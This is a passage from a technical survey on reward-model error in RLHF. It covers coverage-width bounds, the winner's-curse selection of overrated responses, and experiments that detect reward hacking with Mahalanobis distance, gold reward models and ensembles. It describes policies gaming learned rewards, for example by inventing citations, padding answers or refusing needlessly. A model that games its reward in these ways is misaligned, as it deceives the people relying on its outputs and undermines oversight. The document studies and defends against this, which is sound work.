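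Zhu and colleagues also show that, for a fixed source, √n times the parameter error approaches a Gaussian distribution with a fixed covariance when the Bradley–Terry model and the linear reward are correct and the data determine every weight. The error then shrinks as 1/√n in every direction, with a larger constant in weak directions. A small average loss can therefore occur with large errors at a given n, but those errors approach zero as n grows unless the data have no variation in some direction or the model is wrong.

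### Selection of overrated responses

An error in the fitted reward can be positive or negative on a given response. Maximizing the fitted reward makes positive errors more common among the responses that the policy produces. One can prove this without any assumption about the error. As before, write f = r̂ − r for the pointwise error. Let π̂ be the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized fitted reward, and π* the one that maximizes the true reward with the same penalty. Each is the best policy for its own objective, so

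E_π̂[r̂] − β·KL(π̂) ≥ E_π*[r̂] − β·KL(π*) and

E_π*[r] − β·KL(π*) ≥ E_π̂[r] − β·KL(π̂),

where KL(π) is the divergence of π from the reference policy. Adding the two inequalities cancels the penalties and leaves

E_π̂[f] ≥ E_π*[f].

The policy π̂ trained on the fitted reward therefore produces responses that are, on average, at least as overrated as those of the policy that training on the true reward would have produced. By the same inequalities, π̂ scores lower than that policy on the penalized true objective by at most the difference between their average overratings.

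An exact formula compares π̂ with the reference policy. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, write the change in the mean of any reward under KL-penalized training as a covariance under the reference policy. Applied to the error f, their identity is

E_π̂[f] − E_ref[f] = Cov_ref(f, ρ), where ρ = exp(r̂/β) / E_ref[exp(r̂/β)].

It follows directly from the fact that ρ is the density ratio of π̂ to the reference policy and averages 1. Responses with high fitted rewards get a large ρ, and f is one component of the fitted reward. When β is large, ρ is close to 1 + (r̂ − E_ref[r̂])/β, and the change in the mean error is approximately

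(Var_ref(f) + Cov_ref(f, r)) / β.

The variance of the error is never negative, so if the error is unrelated to the true reward, the covariance is zero and training makes the responses more overrated. A sufficiently negative covariance reverses this. For example, a fitted reward that halves every difference in true reward has f = −r/2, up to a constant, and the sum of the variance and covariance is then minus a quarter of the variance of r. Training against such a reward still favors the right responses, though it underrates them.

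*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces this selection effect through economics and management research, where it is called the winner's curse, post-decision surprise or the optimizer's curse. It is an instance of regression to the mean, in which an option picked for its high estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated.

The effect is much stronger when some responses have larger errors than others. Suppose a developer scores 1,000 candidate responses that all have the same true reward, and the errors are independent and Gaussian. For 990 of the responses, the data cover the features well and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. For the other 10, the coverage is poor and the standard deviation is 2. The largest overestimate among the 990 is about 0.32. Each of the 10 has an error below that with probability 0.56, and all of them do with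 probability 0.003. The highest-scoring response therefore comes from the poorly covered 1 percent in 99.7 percent of searches, and its reward is too high by about 3.1, even though the root-mean-square error over all 1,000 candidates is only 0.22.

In a linear reward, an error in one feature's weight affects every response with that feature. In the illustration, the wrong weight on feature 2 adds 2 to a response's estimated reward for each unit of the feature, so a search can find overrated responses systematically by favoring feature 2. A weight that is too low does less harm, because underrating a response matters only when that response would have been the right choice. In the four-response example, if a₃ wins the single comparison, the fitted weight on feature 1 is −1.46, which is 0.46 too low. The greedy policy then avoids feature 1 and picks a₄, the best response.

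### The error along a Gaussian optimization path

With Gaussian features, one can follow the error through training exactly. For a single prompt, suppose that the reference policy's responses have Gaussian feature vectors with mean m and invertible covariance S. The optimal penalized policy multiplies their density by exp(ŵᵀφ/β), an operation called exponential tilting. Apart from constants, the logarithm of the new density is

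−½(φ − m)ᵀS⁻¹(φ − m) + ŵᵀφ/β = −½(φ − m − δ)ᵀS⁻¹(φ − m − δ) + constant, with δ = Sŵ/β.

This is a Gaussian with the same covariance, shifted by δ. The shift goes furthest in directions where the fitted weights are large and the reference responses vary a lot. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, the KL divergence is

KL = ½ δᵀS⁻¹δ.

Suppose also that both responses in each compared pair are independent draws from the reference policy. Their feature difference has mean zero and covariance 2S, so with many pairs the data covariance Σ_D is 2S. The squared coverage width of the mean shift is then

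δᵀΣ_D⁻¹δ = δᵀ(2S)⁻¹δ = ½ δᵀS⁻¹δ = KL.

The width of the mean shift equals the square root of the KL divergence. If the root-mean-square gap error on the data is ε, the fitted reward's estimate of the policy's mean improvement over the reference policy is off by at most ε√KL. For ε = 0.03, this bound is 0.03 at a divergence of 1 and 0.3 at 100. The χ² coefficient for the same Gaussian shift is exp(KL). At a divergence of 10, the coefficient is 22,000 and the width is 3.2.

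The fitted improvement ŵᵀδ grows at the same rate. It equals G√KL, where G is the root-mean-square fitted gap on the data. The error is therefore at most ε/G of the fitted improvement, however far training goes. If the fitted gaps are typically 1 and their errors typically 0.03, the fitted improvement is accurate to within 3 percent. In this model, data drawn from the reference policy are enough to make long optimization safe, provided the true reward is linear in features that stay Gaussian.

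#### Data narrower than the policy

This changes when the compared pairs vary less than pairs drawn from the reference policy would. Suppose for simplicity that S and Σ_D are both diagonal. For direction j, let kⱼ be the mean squared difference in pairs of reference responses divided by the mean squared difference in the data, and let KLⱼ = δⱼ²/(2Sⱼ) be that direction's part of the divergence. Then

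(width of the mean shift)² = ∑ⱼ kⱼ · KLⱼ.

If the data match the policy, every kⱼ is 1 and the sum is the KL divergence. If the data have a hundredth of the policy's variance along some direction, divergence in that direction is multiplied by 100 in the sum, and the width grows ten times as fast with √KL. The KL divergence is the same in both cases because it depends only on the two policies, not on the data.

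In the two-feature illustration, suppose the reference policy's features are independent Gaussians with variance ½. This is an approximation, since real counts of questions and citations are not Gaussian. Two reference responses then have a mean squared difference of 1 in each feature, while the compared pairs have 0.9999 and 0.0001 for features 1 and 2. The ratio k is about 1 for feature 1 and 10,000 for feature 2. The fitted weights are nearly equal, so training moves almost equally along both features.

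| β | KL divergence | Width if the data matched the policy | Width on the actual data | Fitted improvement | True improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 50 | 1.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 100 | 2.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 12.8 | 3.6 | 250 | 5.10 | 0.05 |

The norm of the error on the actual data is 0.028, so the bound on the misstatement is 1.4 at β = 1 and 7.1 at β = 0.2. The misstatements themselves are 1.01 and 5.05. Training on the true reward would have gained 1 and 5 respectively, at nearly the same divergences. With matching data, the same parameter error would have had a norm of 2 instead of 0.028, and the developer would have seen the error in the held-out loss.

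#### Beyond Gaussian features

The square-root law also holds without tilting or a linear reward. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves it for any policy and any quantity with sub-Gaussian tails under the reference policy. Sub-Gaussian means that, for some fixed s², the average of exp(t · (the quantity minus its mean)) is at most what a Gaussian with variance s² would give, for every t. The quantity's means under the policy and the reference then differ by at most √(2s²·KL). Mroueh applies this inequality to rewards, but it also applies to the pointwise error f. For Gaussian features, s² is ε²/2, so the bound is again ε√KL.

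The condition on the tails matters because s can be much larger than the standard deviation. Suppose f is 2 on one reference response in 10,000 and 0 on the rest. Its standard deviation is 0.02. A policy that produces only the overrated responses has a divergence of log 10,000, or 9.2, and a mean error of 2. Using the standard deviation for s would limit the mean error to 0.09. The smallest s for which the inequality holds is about 0.47, more than twenty times the standard deviation. The average squared error doesn't distinguish this case from one in which every response has an error of about 0.02.

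In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) fit a two-layer network to a reward that is a nonlinear function of one hidden direction in Gaussian inputs. They note that a small prediction error under the reference policy doesn't by itself control the value of the tilted policy, because the exponential weighting amplifies mild errors where the reward is high. They therefore fit the network's last layer with weights that emphasize high-reward samples. The resulting bounds limit the range of β for deployment, since a lower β increases both the possible gain and the harm from estimation errors.

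#### The bound does not locate a downturn

Published plots of overoptimization often show the true reward rising at first and later falling. The width doesn't predict where this turn occurs. In the Gaussian model, the true improvement is wᵀSŵ/β, which is linear in 1/β, so the true reward either rises throughout training or falls throughout. In the illustration it rises very slowly. If the reference responses had a variance of 1 in feature 2 and still ½ in feature 1, the true reward would fall by 0.49/β.

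Explaining a downturn in the true reward requires something the model leaves out. Suppose the reference policy leaves one question unanswered and training first adds the missing answer, which raises the true reward by 1. After that, only citations can still raise the fitted reward, and each invented citation lowers the true reward by 1. The turning point depends on how many questions the reference policy leaves unanswered, and the data covariance doesn't include that number.

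Mroueh derives an upper bound on true improvement that can fall as KL divergence grows, but the fall depends on assuming that the fitted reward's overestimation is at least a fixed multiple c of the divergence that training on the true reward would produce. The value of c is unknown before training. If training on the fitted reward produces the same divergence, the bound is √(2s²·KL) − c·KL, where s² now describes the fitted reward, and it peaks at KL = s²/(2c²). *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues that allows four shapes: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. An imperfect reward alone doesn't determine which one occurs.

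### What no method can avoid

In the four-response example, a greedy policy fails, but a more cautious one succeeds on the same data. Zhu and colleagues prove a minimax lower bound of order Λ√(d/n) that applies to every method, where Λ is the limit on the best policy's coverage coefficient.

The proof uses the earlier construction, which has d/3 prompts and where only a fraction 2/Λ² of each prompt's labels involve response A. On each prompt, A's reward is either h above or h below B's, so there are 2^(d/3) possible true rewards. A method that picks the worse of A and B on a prompt loses h there.

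If two true rewards differ on only one prompt, their label probabilities differ only in the (3n/d)·(2/Λ²) comparisons of A with C for that prompt. Each comparison adds at most a constant times h² to the KL divergence between the two label distributions, so the total is at most of order nh²/(dΛ²). If h is a small multiple of Λ√(d/n), this total is below 1, and no test can reliably tell the two rewards apart. By Assouad's lemma, which combines such two-way tests, every method then errs on a constant fraction of the prompts for some true reward, so its mean loss is of order h, which is the bound.

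Suppose there are 10 prompts, a million comparisons and Λ = 10. Each prompt has 100,000 comparisons, of which 2,000 involve A. The standard error of A's estimated reward relative to C is about 2/√2,000, or 0.045, so much smaller differences between A and B will often go undetected. If half the comparisons involved A, the standard error would be 0.009.

Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic policy attains the rate Λ√(d/n) up to constants, so a better algorithm can't remove the loss caused by poor coverage of the best policy. The greedy policy can lose more than this. In the four-response example, the best response has a coefficient of about 1, but the greedy policy's loss still doesn't shrink because the policy picks a response with a coefficient of about √n.

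### Worst cases and typical errors

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when a low expected error guarantees low regret. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy as a share of the range between the best and worst policies, and the error is the mean absolute difference between the fitted and true rewards, divided by the range of the true reward. If the data give every response some probability, a low enough error always guarantees low regret, but the required level is proportional to the probability of the rarest response. If the allowed error is 1 percent and a bad policy's responses make up less than 1 percent of the data, some reward model within the allowed error makes that policy optimal. With 100 bad policies whose responses don't overlap, no data distribution avoids the problem, because at least one of them always has a share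 of 1 percent or less. A KL penalty doesn't rule it out either if, for each prompt, the reference policy gives a bad response a low enough probability. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives the example of harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Such answers are so rare in the data that overrating them hardly affects the training error.

These results show that a bad reward model exists within the allowed error, but they don't show that fitting is likely to produce one. Fluri acknowledges in the summary that deep learning often does better than the worst case and that it remains open how far these failures explain errors seen in practice. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a more favorable bound for a fixed penalty. If the rewards are bounded, the policy trained on the fitted reward falls short in true reward of the one trained on the true reward by at most a constant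 times the root-mean-square error under the reference policy. But the constant depends on β, and the error acts through exp(f/β), so the guarantee can become very weak as β gets small.

The Gaussian model allows a direct comparison of worst and typical errors. Since ŵ = w + Δ, the misstatement of the mean improvement has two parts:

Δᵀδ = ΔᵀSw/β + ΔᵀSΔ/β.

If label noise is the only source of error, ΔᵀSw/β is about equally likely to be positive or negative, and it is smaller than the worst-case bound by a factor of about √d. The other term, ΔᵀSΔ/β, comes from selection and is never negative. With matching data, it equals ε²/(2β), which is ε/G times the bound ε√KL.

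Suppose there are 4,096 features, the fitted gaps are typically 1 and wrong by 0.1, and the KL divergence is 10. The fitted improvement is then 3.2, and the worst-case misstatement of it is 0.32. A typical overstatement is about 1 percent of the fitted improvement, because the selection part is 0.03 and the random part has a standard deviation of about 0.005.

Now suppose that one of the 4,096 directions varies 10,000 times less in the data than in pairs of reference responses, with β and ε unchanged. Label noise contributes about equally to the squared norm in every direction, so the expected selection part is multiplied by the average of the kⱼ, which is 3.4, and rises from 0.03 to about 0.11. One weak direction among thousands therefore does limited damage on average. But the worst-case bound, for a policy that moves only along the weak direction, rises a hundredfold, from 0.32 to 32.

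The two-feature illustration is closer to the worst case because one of its two directions is weak and the one label that matters is wrong. The typical calculation also assumes that the errors come from label noise around a correct linear model. If labelers consistently overlook invented citations, or the network has no feature that represents them, the error has a fixed direction, and neither the factor √d nor more data from the same source reduces it.

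## Estimating coverage for a neural reward model and testing it

The features were given in the two-feature illustration, but with a neural reward model a developer has to take them from the network. No theorem guarantees that the resulting coverage width tracks the reward's error. The developer can test whether it does by computing widths for the policy's responses, collecting labels on some of those responses, and checking whether the errors grow with the width.

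### The procedure

1. Choose a layer of the trained reward model and use its output as φ. The usual choice is the last hidden layer.
2. Run the model on both responses of every training pair and subtract, which gives the feature differences xᵢ.
3. Average xᵢxᵢᵀ to get Σ_D, add λI and invert the result.
4. Save the policy at several stages of training, including the start, and sample responses from each saved copy to the same prompts.
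5. For each prompt, subtract the features of a reference-policy response from those of the policy's response, and compute the width of the difference. Also compute the width of the average difference, which limits the error in the mean reward.
6. Compute the widths of comparison pairs that the reward model never trained on, and see how far the policy's widths exceed them.
7. Sort the policy pairs into bands by width, have people label some from every band, and plot gap error against width.

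Held-out pairs are the right baseline because training pairs look better covered than new pairs from the same source. With λ = 0, the mean squared width is d for the n training pairs, but d·n/(n − d − 1) for new pairs with Gaussian feature differences. With d = 4,096 features and n = 33,000 training pairs, new pairs are typically about 7 percent wider than training pairs. They are 30 percent wider with 10,000 training pairs and more than twice as wide with 5,000. A developer who used the training pairs as the baseline could mistake this extra width for a change in the policy.

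The width of the average difference has a similar bias. The noise left after averaging over m prompts adds about d/m to the squared width. With d = 4,096 features and m = 500 prompts, a policy that hasn't changed would appear to have a width of about 2.9. Splitting the prompts into two halves, with average differences g₁ and g₂, makes it possible to remove this bias. The product g₁ᵀ(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹g₂ equals the true squared width on average because the noise in the two halves is independent.

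### Choosing the features

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use the last hidden layer. They argue that pretraining on large amounts of text gives this layer general-purpose features, while the final weights depend entirely on the comparisons, so the weights are the more likely source of error. They cite experiments in which retraining only the final layer, on data without a misleading correlation, made networks much more robust to that correlation. An earlier layer may keep details that the last layer drops, but the reward isn't linear in the earlier layer's output, so a width computed there measures how unfamiliar a response is and doesn't bound the reward's error. Zhang and colleagues leave earlier layers to future work.

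Their matrix also differs from Σ_D, because they sum the outer products of single responses' features instead of feature differences. For a pair with features e₁ and e₂,

e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ = ½(e₁ − e₂)(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ + ½(e₁ + e₂)(e₁ + e₂)ᵀ.

Comparisons carry information only about e₁ − e₂. The e₁ + e₂ term makes a direction look well covered whenever responses have large values along it, even if the two responses in each pair have the same value.

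Suppose that in each of the illustration's 9,999 ordinary pairs, one response answers no questions, the other answers one, and both invent two citations. Averaged over the pairs, the single-response matrix has diagonal entries of about 1 and 8 and off-diagonal entries of 2. A difference of one invented citation has a width of 0.5 under this matrix, compared with 100 under Σ_D. The norm of the parameter error rises from 0.028 under Σ_D to 5.7 under the single-response matrix, so the product of norm and width still bounds the error. But the comparisons do not keep the single-response norm small, so a small width is little evidence of a small error.

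### Choosing λ and counting dimensions

In the illustration, λ has a large effect on how much wider feature 2 looks than feature 1:

| λ | Width of a difference of 1 in feature 1 | Width of a difference of 1 in feature 2 | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 2.00 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 71 | 1.50 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

When λ is far above every eigenvalue of Σ_D, the width of z is about its ordinary length divided by √λ, so the comparisons barely affect it. When λ is very small, the width depends heavily on the smallest eigenvalues, which are the hardest to estimate.

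No single value of λ suits every network. Multiplying the features by an invertible matrix and adjusting the final weights to match leaves every reward unchanged. It also leaves the widths unchanged at λ = 0, but not at a positive λ. A developer should therefore choose λ relative to the eigenvalues of Σ_D and repeat the analysis with several values. If the ranking of the policy's responses by width changes across these values, the conclusion depends on λ as well as on the data.

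The effective dimension in the table is the sum of μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ) over the eigenvalues μⱼ. A direction adds nearly 1 to the sum if its variance is far above λ and nearly 0 if it is far below. The sum also equals the mean squared width of the training pairs, which makes it a baseline for judging any other squared width.

When many dimensions carry variance, a large shift along one of them can raise the width only slightly. Suppose that 100 of 4,096 eigenvalues are 1, the rest are 0.001, and λ is 0.0001. The effective dimension is about 3,730, so a typical pair has a width of 61. Moving a response by 1 along one weak direction adds 909 to its squared width but raises the width only to about 68, or 11 percent. If the features were Gaussian, however, the squared width would have risen by about eleven standard deviations. A response's width is therefore better judged by its percentile among the held-out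 widths than by its ratio to the typical width. With λ = 0.1, the effective dimension falls to 130 and the same shift adds only 10 to the squared width.

### Measuring the gap error on policy pairs

The last step requires labels on the policy's own responses. As *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* points out, benchmark accuracy can be misleading when the benchmark's responses differ substantially from the policy's.

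Two labels per pair, from different people, are enough to estimate the error. Let q be the fitted probability that a labeler prefers the policy's response, and p the true probability. Let y₁ and y₂ be the labels, each 1 if the labeler prefers that response and 0 otherwise. Because the labels are independent, the product

(y₁ − q)(y₂ − q)

averages (p − q)². Its mean over a band of pairs therefore estimates the squared error in probability, and the unknown entropy of the labels doesn't enter. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so the root-mean-square gap error is at least four times the root-mean-square error in probability.

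In the illustration, q is 0.73 and p is 0.27 for the response with one more invented citation. The product averages 0.21, which implies a gap error of at least 1.85, and the true error is 2. With 100 such pairs, the standard error of the average is about 0.035. The developer can find these pairs by their large width, without suspecting citations beforehand. Detecting small errors takes many more labels. If the fitted gaps are near 0 and wrong by 0.3, the product averages only 0.0055, and reducing the standard error to half that average takes about 8,000 pairs.

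If label noise around a correct linear model is the only source of error, the typical gap error is the width divided by √(σ′n), where σ′ is the sigmoid's slope. The plot of error against width is then a straight line through the origin. In the illustration, the line's slope is 1/√(0.197 × 10,000), or about 0.0225, so the typical error at a width of 100 is 2.3. This is only a rough guide because feature 2 has a single label. Large errors at small widths point to a cause other than label noise.

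Width, fitted reward and response length may all increase during training, so a plot that pools several stages can show a relation between width and error that doesn't hold within any one stage. A stricter test compares responses from the same stage that have similar fitted gaps.

### Mahalanobis distance and reward hacking

Reward hacking means that a policy earns high fitted rewards without giving people what they want. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, detect it with a distance closely related to the coverage width. Their reward model, InfoRM, has an intermediate layer called an information bottleneck. The model is trained to predict the labels from this layer, with a penalty for keeping information about the response that the prediction doesn't need.

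They tested four language models: Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned each one on demonstrations, fitted reward models to Anthropic's public comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained policies with PPO, the most common reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose. They then computed the mean m and covariance S of the bottleneck features over responses from the fine-tuned model. The Mahalanobis distance of a response with features φ is

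√((φ − m)ᵀS⁻¹(φ − m)).

This distance has the form of a coverage width, with m as the reference vector and S in place of Σ_D. If both responses in every compared pair were independent draws from the fine-tuned model for a single prompt, Σ_D would be 2S and the distance would be √2 times the width. In general, S and Σ_D need not be proportional, because S doesn't depend on which pairs labelers compared. The distance measures how unusual a response is for the starting model, not how poorly the comparisons determine its reward.

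Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 identify hacked responses using guidelines based on common symptoms: excessive caution, answers that miss the question, and verbose or repetitive text. The flagged responses had much larger distances, while the unflagged responses stayed close to those of the fine-tuned model. Miao and colleagues report this pattern for all four models on fifteen data sets. On Llama2-7B with AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, they also tried Euclidean and cosine distance, and neither clearly separated the flagged responses. A very large λ turns the coverage width into a multiple of Euclidean length, so this result suggests that too large a λ could make hacked responses harder to detect.

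They also measure how severe hacking is by the share of responses that are outliers. If the starting model's features are Gaussian with d dimensions, the squared distance follows a χ² distribution with d degrees of freedom. A response counts as an outlier if the probability of a distance at least as large is below a threshold such as 1 percent. The share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. To make the starting distribution closer to Gaussian, they drop its most extreme responses. This shrinks the estimated covariance, so a 1 percent threshold may flag more than 1 percent of ordinary responses.

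Held-out accuracy did little to predict which policies would get worse during training. On Llama2-7B, a standard reward model scored 73.6 percent on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and InfoRM scored 73.7. But policies trained on the standard model got markedly worse late in training, as judged by GPT-4, while those trained on InfoRM avoided the decline on the helpfulness prompts. The reward models differed more on RewardBench, an outside benchmark, where the standard model scored 64.9 percent and InfoRM scored 68.7.

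These experiments have no true reward, so they don't establish how the distance relates to gap error. GPT-4 checked for conspicuous faults such as repetition and needless refusal, which may be easier to separate from ordinary responses than subtle factual errors. The separation also depended on the bottleneck. In a visual comparison, outliers in the standard reward model's features, which most developers would use, were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to hacked responses.

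### Tests with a stronger model as the true reward

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced a way to measure reward error directly. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes their design, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human labelers, a smaller proxy model learns to imitate it, and the policy trains on the proxy's rewards. The experimenter can compute both rewards for any response. Tang and colleagues describe the original experiments as measuring how the difference between the two rewards grows as the policy optimizes the proxy.

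Later tests have found the same divergence with newer kinds of reward model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies language models that act as judges, some of which reason before they rate. Between steps 320 and 460, one policy trained on such a judge rose steadily from 1808 to 1972 in that judge's ratings, but fell from 803 to 502 in the ratings of a common gold judge. If the gold ratings use the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would prefer the step-320 policy's answer about 85 percent of the time. The paper cautions that this is a divergence between two judges, not evidence that people would find the answers worse. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a similar rise and fall in overall performance and attributes it to syntactic patterns that raise the reward without improving the answers.

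Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, estimated the chance that training leaves a policy worse than the reference policy under a gold reward. With ordinary PPO, this chance rose from 28 to 64 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 16 to 38 percent for the smaller Pythia-1.4B as they let the policy move further from the reference policy.

Zhang and colleagues used the gold design to test whether a covariance-based width tracks the reward's error. The gold model had 13 billion parameters, and the proxy and the policy had 7 billion each. They trained on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons and on TL;DR, a data set of summaries of online posts. They recorded responses every 10 PPO steps, along with both rewards and the width computed from the proxy's last layer. On both data sets, the gold reward eventually fell while the proxy reward kept rising,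 and the width grew with the difference between them.

This is encouraging evidence for an ordinary last layer, but it is hard to reconcile with the scattered outliers that Miao and colleagues found. Differences in method could explain the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues built their matrix from the compared responses and measured error by a gold reward, while Miao and colleagues built theirs from the starting model's responses and used GPT-4's list of symptoms. However, both width and error grew during training in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which may account for part of the relation. Their results don't show how well the width would rank responses from a single stage. Using a gold reward also favors such methods, because gold and proxy models from the same family may represent responses similarly, and people may care about properties that neither model represents.

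### Disagreement between reward models

A common alternative to the width is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores disagree. Zhang and colleagues compared the width with an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, about the same total size as the 7-billion-parameter proxy. On TL;DR, the ensemble's disagreement did not rise steadily with the error, and adding two more models did not help.

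Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models with the same configuration and data, and measured how much the models disagreed on RewardBench. The scores run from 1 to 20. The table gives medians, converted from the reported variances.

| Category | Standard deviation of the preferred response's score | Standard deviation of the reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Hard chat | 2.1 | 0.5 |
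| Safety | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Reasoning | 2.1 | 0.1 |

On reasoning, the models' single scores differed by about 2 points, but the gaps between scores were almost identical across models. Most of the difference was therefore a constant that comparisons don't determine and that doesn't affect the policy. Using single scores would have made reasoning look about as uncertain as chat. Subtracting a reference response's score avoids this problem for ensembles, as it does for the width.

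Ensemble disagreement can also be too small, because models trained on the same data learn from the same misleading labels. In the two-feature illustration, refitting the linear reward ten times gives the same weights each time, so the disagreement is zero even though the weight on feature 2 is wrong by 2. Refitting on random resamples of the pairs would reveal the problem, since about 37 percent of resamples leave out the only pair that determines this weight.

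In the gold-reward tests by Banerjee and colleagues, disagreement contained useful information, but how much it helped depended on how they used it. When they allowed the most movement from the reference policy, subtracting a multiple of the variance from the reward lowered the risk for Qwen2.5-7B only from 64 to 62 percent. Dividing the centered reward by the variance lowered the risk to 5 percent.

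### A policy scored against an answer key

When questions have known answers, a reward's error can be measured without a gold model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on a judge's estimated probability that each answer was correct. The experiment measured the reward's error on all 25,600 answers the policy produced in a run by checking each against a key.

The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so it did not become inflated. On the policy's own answers, the reward's mean squared error was 0.077, compared with 0.106 for a standard judge built on the same model.

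A mean squared error of 0.077 corresponds to a typical error of 0.28 on a single answer, several times the error in the average. A constant underestimate of 0.05 would cancel in every reward gap, but errors that vary between answers don't. The flat curve therefore shows that the policy did not learn to produce systematically overrated answers, but it doesn't show that the reward was accurate on each answer. Training was also short, and correctness judged by an answer key is less open to dispute than most preferences. In 57 percent of the groups of eight answers used for training, the answers were all right or all wrong, so a more accurate reward could do little to guide the policy there.

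### Small widths with large errors

If two responses have the same features, their difference has a width of zero and they get the same fitted reward, no matter how much their true rewards differ. A neural network can map a new kind of response onto features that the data cover well, and the width is then small even if the fitted reward is wrong.

Suppose, in a variation on the illustration, that the network counts citations but doesn't represent whether they are real. Half of the 10,000 compared pairs differ by one real citation, which labelers value at 0.5, so the fitted weight on citations is close to 0.5. The policy then learns to invent citations, each of which lowers the true reward by 1. One more citation has a width of 1.4, and label noise would account for an error of about 0.03, but the actual error is about 1.5 because the model adds 0.5 where the true reward falls by 1. More comparisons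 between responses with real citations would make the weight more precise but wouldn't reduce this error.

A bottleneck can make such a failure more likely, because a layer trained to discard whatever doesn't help predict the existing labels may discard the property that distinguishes a new kind of bad response. As a precaution, developers can also compute distances at an earlier layer. Responses that look ordinary in the last layer but unusual in an earlier one are good candidates for labeling. Developers also need labels on narrow-width pairs, because they can't discover this failure by checking only the widest pairs.

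#### Features that change during training

The proof of the bound on the data-covariance norm assumes that label noise averages to zero for given features. When developers train the whole network, the features depend on the labels, so this assumption may fail. Recomputing Σ_D after training gives the right covariance for the final features, but it doesn't restore the guarantee.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming an infinitely wide network, in which training barely changes the features. Even then, their bound on the reward's error is a multiple of the uncertainty width plus a constant. They drop the constant because it doesn't affect how responses rank by uncertainty, but it does affect the size of the bound.

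Splitting the data avoids the problem for a finite network. The developer trains the network on half of the comparisons, freezes it, and fits a new final layer on the other half. The frozen features don't depend on the second half's labels, so the linear bound applies, but with half as many comparisons. The bound still requires the true reward to be linear in the frozen features.

#### Rewards that are not linear in the features

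When the true reward is wᵀφ plus a remainder h, the gap error on a new pair is at most

(norm of Δ) × (width) + |h(s, a) − h(s, b)|.

More comparisons can shrink the norm, but they have no effect on the remainder, which is an approximation error.

For example, suppose labelers assign a value of 1 to each of the first two questions a response answers and 0 to any others. If the compared responses answer 0, 1 or 2 questions and each pair differs by one, every true gap is 1 and a linear reward with weight 1 fits perfectly. A policy trained on this reward may then answer 5 questions, most of which the user never asked. Compared with a response that answers 2, the fitted gap is 3 and the true gap is 0, so the error is 3. The width is only 3, and with 10,000 comparisons label noise would explain an error of about 0.07.

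Refitting the final layer on half the comparisons helps distinguish errors caused by label noise from errors caused by missing features or a nonlinear reward. Label-noise errors should become about √2 times as large, while the others should stay about the same.

### What a single-index analysis proves

Higuchi and colleagues also analyze how their two-layer network learns its features. They use a single-index model, in which the true reward depends on the input x only through one number, θᵀx. The reward is g(θᵀx), where x is Gaussian with d independent coordinates, θ is the hidden direction, and g is a polynomial with an upper bound. The labels are noisy measurements of the reward itself, not comparisons.

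The network has N neurons, each with its own direction. Their directions start out random, so in high dimensions they are almost perpendicular to θ. Training first adjusts these directions, giving a sample with label y the weight exp(y/β₁). The analysis proves that a constant fraction of the neurons align with θ, provided that β₁ is above a threshold that doesn't grow with d. Up to logarithms and a factor that depends on β₁, the number of samples needed to get beyond the random start is of order

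d^max(p − 1, 1).

Here p is the generative exponent, the lowest degree at which some transformation of the reward correlates with a Hermite polynomial in θᵀx. Hermite polynomials are a standard family of polynomials that are uncorrelated with each other when their input is Gaussian.

The exponential weighting can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to find the direction. For example, g(u) = −u⁴ + 6u² − 3 is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree below 4, so a method that uses only correlations with the reward itself needs on the order of d³ samples. Expanding exp(y/β₁) in powers of y also gives a squared term. The square of this reward correlates with a polynomial of degree 2, so p = 2 and about d samples are enough. But if β₁ is too small, a few misleading samples with high labels can dominate training before the neurons have found the direction.

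The second stage freezes the directions and fits the final weights on T new samples. The authors then bound how far the resulting policy falls short of a target policy in true reward. Besides terms for using a different penalty weight and for restricting the inputs to a bounded region, the bound contains a learning term proportional to

β^(−(α+3)/2) · (1/N + ε) + β^(−1−(α+1)/4) · (Tδ)^(−1/4).

β is the penalty weight of the deployed policy, ε measures how far the aligned neurons are from θ, and δ sets the probability that the bound fails. α depends on the shape of g at its highest point and is 1/2 for an ordinary quadratic peak. A coverage factor multiplies the whole expression. It measures how well the weighted training data cover the policies between the one that the true reward would produce and the one that the fitted reward produces.

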